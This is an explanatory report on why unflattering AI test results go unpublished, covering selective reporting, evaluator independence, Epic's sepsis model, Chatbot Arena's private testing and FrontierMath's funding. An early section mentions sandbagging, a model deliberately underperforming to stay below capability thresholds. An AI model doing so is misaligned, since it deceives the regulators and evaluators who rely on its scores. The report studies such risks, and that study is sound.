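# Incentives against reporting unfavorable stress tests of AI models

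## What counts as an unflattering result, and who decides whether it is published

Companies that develop artificial intelligence models test what the models can do and how they behave, both before and after release, and publish some of the resulting scores and written findings. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the developer's reported scores instead of testing it themselves, partly because reading scores takes no computing power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that the leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. A company in that position has reasons to look harder for favorable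 results than for unfavorable ones, which can skew the public record even if nobody there lies.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a company sells a model that examines photographs of welds and flags the cracked ones. The model learned from photographs of one factory's welds. On 1,000 new photographs from the same factory it gives the right answer 920 times, or 92%. A second factory has older cameras and dimmer lights, and there the model is right only 71% of the time, so its error rate has more than tripled, from 8% to 29%. The 71% is an out-of-distribution result: a result on data or conditions that differ from those the developer used to train and tune the model. The company could also go looking for trouble, say by smearing oil on the lens or asking an engineer to disguise a crack. That would be a stress test, a test under unusual, extreme or hostile conditions, meant to find where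 a model fails. (Bank supervisors use the same phrase for an exercise that tests a bank's capital, which is a different thing.)

Both numbers are accurate, so a brochure that prints only the 92% contains no false statement. But the owner of a third factory would much rather know about the 71%.

### Low scores that hurt and high scores that hurt

A low score on a performance test, such as the weld test, reduces sales. When developers test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, a high score is the unfavorable result because it can bring delay, expensive safeguards or regulation. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes how governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny. It discusses the risk that a model will underperform on purpose to stay below the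 threshold, which researchers call sandbagging.

A developer can get the same low score without any scheming by the model, because drawing out an ability can take better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts, and sometimes extra training. If a model succeeds at a simulated break-in on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt will record a failure nine times out of ten. A tester who allows twenty independent attempts will see at least one success about 88% of the time, and a real attacker can usually try twenty times. Weak effort by the tester can therefore make a model look safe. A developer that publishes a poor performance score is admitting something against its own interest, so the score probably deserves some trust. But a low score for a dangerous ability is the result the developer was hoping for, so the reader needs to know how hard the testers tried.

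However, a company doesn't always have an incentive to report low danger scores. When it announces that its model can find unknown security holes, it also tells customers that the model is very good with software and investors that the company is ahead. An alarming result can be an advertisement, particularly if it produces headlines and no restrictions. Tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users, don't fit either pattern neatly. A bad result on these tests both puts off customers and worries regulators, and it seems less likely to attract buyers.

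### Four points at which a bad result can be lost

A bad result can fail to reach the public in four ways:

1. Nobody runs the test.
2. Somebody runs the test weakly, so that the failure doesn't show.
3. Somebody runs the test properly and withholds the result.
4. The developer publishes the result in a form that hides it.

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws a similar list from the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. Firms in those industries influenced what research took place, controlled who saw it, shaped how far people trusted it and avoided acknowledging risks. The last two practices go further than the list above, since a firm can also attack evidence that is already public.

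The easiest way for a developer to avoid an unflattering result is not to run the test. Reuel's team interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit model developers about testing for social harms such as bias. One said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others gave more innocent explanations, including too few staff and a lack of good tests. Ten interviews are too few to establish how often each explanation applies, but they do show that developers sometimes choose evaluations for commercial reasons, before there is any result to suppress. A duty to publish may make this worse, because a firm that must disclose whatever it finds has a reason not to test. Economists have modelled this problem formally.

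One easy way to weaken a test is to make it small. Suppose the weld company tries its model on just 20 photographs from the second factory. If the model's true accuracy there is 71%, it still has about a one-in-eight chance of getting 17 or more right, which the company could report as 85% or better. Outside testers can also end up running weak tests without choosing to. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit evaluators' access to details of the model and demand very fast turnaround.

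If the company runs five separate batches of 20 photographs, the chance that at least one batch reaches 85% rises to about 50%. Publishing that batch and dropping the other four would be selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a research team that runs three trials and publishes only the one that came out well. Companies sometimes leave out a whole subject. One of Reuel's interviewees said of environmental costs that companies don't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

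An unflattering result can be published in a form that makes it hard to notice. The weld company could pool its 1,000 photographs from the first factory with 100 from the second and report 90% accuracy "across two sites". That figure is correct (991 right out of 1,100), but it hides the 71% accuracy at the second factory. Missing context can also make results hard to judge. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, some by developers and some by outside bodies, and graded how fully each explained its background on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.86. Only seven specified what access and resources the testers had, and only three gave any details of how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. The grades measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, so some of these evaluations may have been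 excellent, but a reader would have trouble telling which.

Pooling results at least leaves a trace that a careful reader might question. When a result is withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was ever run.

### Who does the testing

First-party evaluation is testing by the model's developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by an outside body. Ordinary usage counts both independent and contracted outside testers as third parties, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls contracted work second-party evaluation. The distinction matters whenever the developer pays an outside tester.

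Developers describe their testing in a model report, often called a model card or system card, which they publish with the model. Reuel's team compared 186 of these reports with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on seven social topics including bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because the team found outside studies by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it didn't cover. Outsiders also can't replace developers on everything, because only the developer knows some facts, such as how much computing power went into training.

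Discussions of this problem often mention two safeguards: independent validation and registration. Independent validation means that a model is checked by people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a caveat from workshop participants, that no organization should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Registration means publicly recording, before a test is run, what the testers will measure and how they will judge it. Medical researchers use it routinely, and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), a study of clinicians working with AI predictions, fixed its hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. If the weld company had registered its five batches, anyone could have asked about the missing four. For tests of chemical and biological dangers, *What do model reports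 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends a looser version, in which developers state in advance what sort of evidence would point to a substantially higher risk than expected, without binding themselves to a rigid threshold.

### Who gains and who loses

A published bad result affects more people than the developer, and most of them have mixed interests.

| Party | Possible gain from a published bad result | Possible loss |
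|---|---|---|
| Developer | Credibility for its other results; pressure to fix the fault; publicity, if the result shows a powerful ability | Sales, time, legal or regulatory trouble |
| Test owner (the body that builds and runs a benchmark) | A name for a test that developers can't easily flatter | Funding, cooperation or early access from developers |
| Outside evaluator | Reputation for finding real faults | Repeat business and access; exposure to legal threats |
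| Government tester | Evidence for rules or warnings | Cooperation, where developers give access voluntarily |
| Customer | A chance to avoid or limit a bad purchase | Value of a product already bought, and some embarrassment |

Customers stand to gain the most from the publication of unflattering results but have the least say in it. Kalkar and colleagues point out that organizations using other companies' models rarely get the information they would need from the developer to test those models in their own setting. Governments have more power, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators who can order an evaluation seldom know the subject well enough to design its criteria, though the paper also offers its own method as the remedy.

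Outside evaluators have their own reasons to avoid reporting unfavorable results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing access or facing legal threats when they probe models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators who work by agreement with a developer may soften their findings if they depend on it for future work or grow close to its staff. A developer that can order a review whenever it likes may also order one mainly when it expects good news. Kalkar's team points to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

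### Control over publication

An outside evaluator may find a serious fault and still have no right to tell anyone. Its contract may let the tested company block the whole review (a publication veto) or remove parts of it (a redaction right). These terms became a subject of public dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

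The companies said they were worried about trade secrets, and the concern had some basis, since evaluators working inside one laboratory could carry its methods to a rival. But the same facts can be commercially valuable and necessary for judging a model's risk. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive material, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. That statement seems especially useful, because readers would know when something important is missing even if they can't learn what it is.

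OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors show how much depends on the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September included time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay can protect users while engineers repair a security hole, but it can also mean that the public first hears of a fault along with news of its repair. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that one of them, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception, which is a direct check on whether tests are run weakly. Another group secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work,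 a term that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

### Why banking is a natural comparison

Large banks also use models to estimate how much they could lose on their loans and trades, and regulators have let some of them use those estimates to work out how much capital they must hold against losses. A lower estimate of risk lets a bank do more business with the same capital, much as a low score for a dangerous ability can let an AI developer release a model sooner. Bank supervisors call the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model "model risk", and since 2011 US guidance has called for checks by people independent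 of those who built the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, also keeps staff continuously on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. Banking therefore has years of experience with getting firms to report unfavorable results honestly when they would profit from better ones, a problem that AI companies and their evaluators are now negotiating contract by contract.

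## The Epic sepsis model: weak results found by an outside hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model meant to give earlier warning. The model recalculates each patient's risk score, from 0 to 100, about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

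Those customers had Epic's own figures for how well the model worked. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). They compared the scores the model had given adult patients at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, with what happened to those patients. The sample covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

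Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team got 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so chance variation in the sample can't explain the gap.

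Michigan Medicine sent an alert when the score reached 6, which happened in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Epic's own figures on false alarms were only slightly better at a low threshold. According to an Epic report cited in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4%, and 50% were correct at a threshold of 40%.

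The Michigan paper reports that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, misread this figure and reported that the model caught only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which is a harsher claim. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 cases the model missed still got timely antibiotics. That leaves about 680 that both the model and the clinicians missed, so the model caught 183 of the roughly 870 patients whom clinicians had missed, or 21%. Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defense, though finding each one took about 38 alerts.

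### Why the two sets of figures differed

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis. He thought the company had poorly defined sepsis and when it begins.

Epic had also built the model on different patients, using about 405,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015 at three health systems that didn't include Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Large teaching hospitals tend to get many such patients.

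Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing habits vary between hospitals and even departments. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Timing probably mattered most. Epic dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Such a model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor is already treating the patient. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

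| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is above Epic's whole range, so the choice of which scores to count could by itself account for the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results, though the other differences may also have contributed. The 0.47 seems the most relevant figure for doctors, because they learn little from an alert about a patient who is already being treated.

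Earlier prediction is harder, so the whole fall should not be attributed to the model copying doctors. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, and had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The complaint about the threshold is weak because the AUC covers every possible threshold, so a different choice would have left it at 0.63. A higher threshold would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The setting wasn't hypothetical either, because Michigan Medicine had adopted a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range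 of 5 to 8.

The point about tuning is stronger. Two Epic clinicians wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that the company had built a "validation utility" that let every health system measure the model's performance on its own patients. Epic also said that customers could see the formula and accuracy figures. If so, any customer could have found the weakness. But material that only customers can see doesn't help outside researchers or a hospital comparing products, and the Michigan team complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

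Epic also pointed to patients' outcomes, citing a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated use of the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an interview with Siwicki, the company's nursing director described a trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, that ended early because the approach was working. She credited "people, process and technology working in concert". These results are compatible with the low AUC, because a hospital that organizes a team to respond to alerts may well save lives even with a mediocre model. They suggest that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a hospital should switch the alerts off.

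### The revised model

According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before use, and switched to a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. Version 2 of the model came out in 2022. Both changes addressed problems that outside researchers had raised, so publication probably helped, although Epic may already have been working on improvements.

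Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own. The original model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Singh and the lead author of the critical 2021 paper both worked on the study, which makes the good result more believable.

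False alarms were still a problem. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of alerted patients did not have sepsis, and Michigan again had the worst figures. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, which a hospital would still have to detect. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results may not hold without tuning. The definition of sepsis also matters, since in 2026 Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the performance of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition they applied.

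In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original model and 95 used version 2.

### Who had a reason to run the test

Epic had little commercial reason to look for this weakness. It already had respectable figures, and stricter counting would have given it worse ones to show customers. Hospitals had more to gain, since their staff had to answer the alerts and their patients suffered when the model missed a case. But a hospital that does a careful study pays for all of it, while most of the benefit goes to other hospitals. Many hospitals also lack the data scientists to do one. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients.

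Michigan was unusual in having people whose jobs and interests gave them reason to test the model. According to Healthcare Innovation, the health system asked Singh to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning, and he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about their products. Academics also get credit for publishing a surprising result about a widely used product, while a manager who bought the product mostly faces uncomfortable questions about the purchase.

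Just as important, the researchers needed very little from Epic. Their hospital had licensed the software, which had already calculated the scores, and the hospital's own records showed which patients had developed sepsis. Unlike evaluators who depend on an AI company for access, the Michigan team already had the data it needed, and a medical journal was willing to publish the results.

### How often outsiders check a medical model

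Medical researchers call this external validation, which means testing an existing model on data from a different source than the data used to build it. It is rare. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination* (Siontis and colleagues, 2015) looked at 127 newly published prediction models and found external validations for only 32 (25%). Only 22 (17%) had one by an entirely separate group of authors. The median fall in AUC was 0.05 overall, 0.04 when the validators included some of the original authors, and 0.05 when they didn't.

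That difference is surprisingly small. It suggests that testing on new patients matters more than who does the testing, at least among published results. A review of published papers would miss any validation that the original authors withheld.

*Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* found a similar pattern in stomach cancer models. Of 101 models, 81 had no external validation, and 22 of the 32 existing validations appeared in the same paper as the model. The median fall in performance on external validation was about 0.03, but results ranged from a slight improvement to a loss of 0.29. By these standards, the Epic model's lack of outside testing before 2021 was ordinary for a medical model, but its fall of 0.13 to 0.20 was unusually large. Hundreds of hospitals were also using the Epic model, so the result mattered much more than it would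 have for a model nobody had adopted.

Requiring external validation might not fix this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* criticizes journals for refusing papers without it, since researchers may respond with a validation that is too small or uses unrepresentative patients. Such a validation would meet the journal's requirement but leave readers no better informed.

### Models that tie on the usual test

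A developer can also miss a weakness unintentionally. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the part they held back. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that one training process can produce many models that score equally well on the held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. They called this problem underspecification.

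Suppose the weld company trains ten models that differ only in their random starting points. All ten are about 92% accurate at the first factory, but at the second their accuracy ranges from 60% to 80%. The ordinary test gives the company no reason to prefer one model over another, so it could easily sell the worst one.

D'Amour and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found this pattern in real systems. Image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but clearly different accuracy on distorted ones. Models for detecting eye disease differed in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day in hospital records, the predictions of kidney injury models changed by different amounts, which suggests that some models relied more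 on hospital routine and less on the patient's condition.

Epic's first model had a weakness similar to that last one. In the comparison by Kamran and colleagues, Epic's model and the simple one performed almost equally well until the comparison was limited to scores from before treatment. Underspecification isn't the main explanation for this, because Epic's definition of onset was itself a problem.

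A stress test would help a developer choose the most robust of several models with the same ordinary test scores, so the developer has a commercial reason to run one privately. It has much less reason to publish the results, particularly if rivals report only their ordinary scores.

Scores for language models can also fall when the questions change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics questions, each in two ways. One version could still be solved by the original method, and the other changed the problem slightly so that the method no longer worked. On the second kind, accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers found models applying a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. Some of the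 drop was presumably because the new problems were harder, so it doesn't measure memorization alone, and newer models have long since replaced both of these. Still, someone who saw only the scores on the original questions would have overestimated how well either model coped with unfamiliar ones. Developers' own reports have many gaps like this, but outsiders could fill this one using public questions and ordinary access to the models.

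## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: tests whose owners depend on the companies tested

The Michigan researchers could publish an embarrassing result about Epic's model because they needed almost nothing from Epic. The people who run the best-known public tests of AI models depend much more on the companies whose models they test. They want access to new models, preferably before release, and they need funding. In 2025 this dependence caused trouble for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote, and for the owner of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid for.

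### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types in a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. It gives every AI model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

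P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The site's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, multiplies each by about 174 and adds 1,000. A lead of 400 points then corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

If model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, the odds are 64 to 36, which works out to a gap of 100 points. If B beats model C in 60 of 100 votes, B is 70 points ahead of C. Even if voters have never compared A with C, the method puts A 170 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 73% of the time.

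Chance affects these scores, as it does any poll. For a model facing equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

### Many versions tested, one score published

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies were testing many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names. Each company saw the scores for all its versions, then released the version it preferred. Arena published only that version's score.

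The researchers found the hidden versions by running a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. If a model consistently answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta, they attributed it to Meta.

| Company | Private versions on the main leaderboard | Additional ones on the leaderboard for images |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
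| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

These counts are rough because models sometimes misidentify their maker, and 14 more private models did not identify their maker. Meta was also about to release its Llama 4 models, so those three months probably exaggerate its usual lead over the others. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

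Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They say in the paper that they began looking into Arena because they thought it was showing one of those models too rarely. Cohere's private versions in the table came from the study, which included a live test of how much a company could gain.

In that test, the team submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance can explain the 17-point gap. But a company that can publish only the higher-scoring copy moves up several places without having a better model. The team also submitted two versions of a larger model that did well on slightly different tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and a gap that size probably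 reflects some real difference in what voters liked.

Private testing also benefits the company by letting it collect the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained one model three times, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's operators replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence of how human voters would respond. Their caution is reasonable, but they had designed ArenaHard to predict the site's own ranking, and it does so closely.

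### What picking the best of N adds

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The largest error is below x only if all ten are, so if each error has probability F(x) of being below x, the largest has probability F(x)^10. The mean of that distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so with a standard error of 6.3 points, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 10 points too high through luck alone.

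| Versions tested (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true value | Extra points at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A ten-point gain means winning 51.4% of votes instead of 50%, which no user would notice, although it can affect rank when several models have nearly equal scores. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so Meta's 27 versions would have raised its score only about 3 points more than ten versions would.

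The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, their errors are independent, each gets 3,000 votes, and the company releases the one that scored highest. It also assumes that the published score is based on the same votes the company used to choose. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes after release and pools them with the old ones, the 10-point gain from luck falls to about 5, and it keeps falling as votes come in. The gain is larger with fewer votes, about 17 points for the best of ten versions at 1,000 votes each.

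Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that gave much bigger gains. The gain is about 100 points for ten versions in the paper's summary box, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text and appendix. The box seems to be left over from an earlier draft, so the smaller figure is the better one to use. Both gains are far above what luck alone would produce because the simulated versions differed in true quality. A 100-point gain from ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the random error at 3,000 votes. A 50-point gain from twenty would require about 27.

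Versions of a model do differ in quality, so this assumption is more realistic than equal quality, but it also means that most of the gain reflects a better model. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 32 points above the average version. Roughly 29 of those points reflect a real difference that would persist with more votes, and only about 3 are luck.

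### Llama 4 Maverick

Voters' preferences can be a poor guide to what a customer will get. In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that when people tried the version Meta had released to the public, it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version that had won the votes.

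Meta had entered a different model, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The company said this version was optimized for chat, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied that Meta had trained on test sets. The label was visible, so Meta hadn't entirely hidden the substitution, but many readers thought the ranking was for the model they could download.

In a public statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the votes, with the answers voters saw, so that people could judge for themselves. They also added the public version of the model to the site.

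*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer after he left that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is one former insider's account, but it fits what users saw. Using the best version for each test is another way of picking the best of N, and it can mislead even when every score is accurate, because customers can't buy one model that has all of the scores.

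### Arena's reply

Arena's operators disputed most of Singh and colleagues' findings. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said their own simulation showed a gain of only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that new votes would soon remove the gain. The table above gives 14 points for that case, and an approximate formula in the study's appendix gives 18, so the three estimates of how much luck can add to a score don't differ much.

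The main disagreement is over differences in quality between the versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objected that the spread among the study's simulated versions was simply chosen, and that the simulation mixed real differences with random error. It also argued that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is Arena's best argument, because if a company has ten candidates and releases the one that people like most, its customers may well be better off, and the published score is nearly right for the model they get.

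It doesn't answer the complaint about unpublished scores, though, which is why Arena's first response disappointed Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, which they said stops companies from reporting only their highest score. Willison pointed out that a company could still submit dozens of versions and release the top scorer, while the other scores stayed hidden. If those hidden scores showed that 26 versions did much worse than the one Meta chose, that would suggest that the winning score depends on some narrow adjustment of style, and a buyer might want to know that before relying on it.

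The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for, that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that originally ran the site, had published rules for testing unreleased models. But Arena also promised in its response that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions at once, which implies that the old one didn't. The option was of little use to developers who didn't know about it, and Singh and colleagues write that Cohere learned of the practice only in discussions with Arena that began in November 2024.

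### The rules since then

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither, and instead added a rule to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* that lets all developers test multiple versions before release, "subject to our system's constraints".

Arena did make some changes that help. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Under its more recent policies, Arena marks a score as preliminary if the model collected any votes before release, and keeps the label until the model has enough new votes. This deals with most of the luck in the scores, provided readers notice the label. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired.

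Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, a company that wants a ranking before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the release version.

The latest version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still has very different rules for released and unreleased models. Once Arena starts testing a released model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. A company can withdraw an unreleased model at any point, and if the test finishes, Arena gives the company the results privately. The company can therefore see a bad result before the rule against withdrawal applies.

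Arena defends this by saying that AI companies test many versions privately anyway, and that its site at least lets the public take part. That's true, and requiring Arena to publish every score might drive companies back to private testing. But outsiders learn very little from taking part if they never see the results.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization, hired expert mathematicians to write very difficult problems for FrontierMath, a test for a new generation of AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and cited its FrontierMath score as evidence of a breakthrough. According to Branford and Kraft, most readers of the announcement didn't know that OpenAI had funded the test, or that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then. They also report that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

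Epoch AI disclosed the funding on the day of the announcement, and a public argument followed in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. Some of them hadn't known who was paying for their problems or who would be able to see them. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen, to check the company's results independently.

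None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers had no good way to check. Branford and Kraft say the arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which seems too strong, since OpenAI may have kept its verbal promise and o3's score may have been entirely fair.

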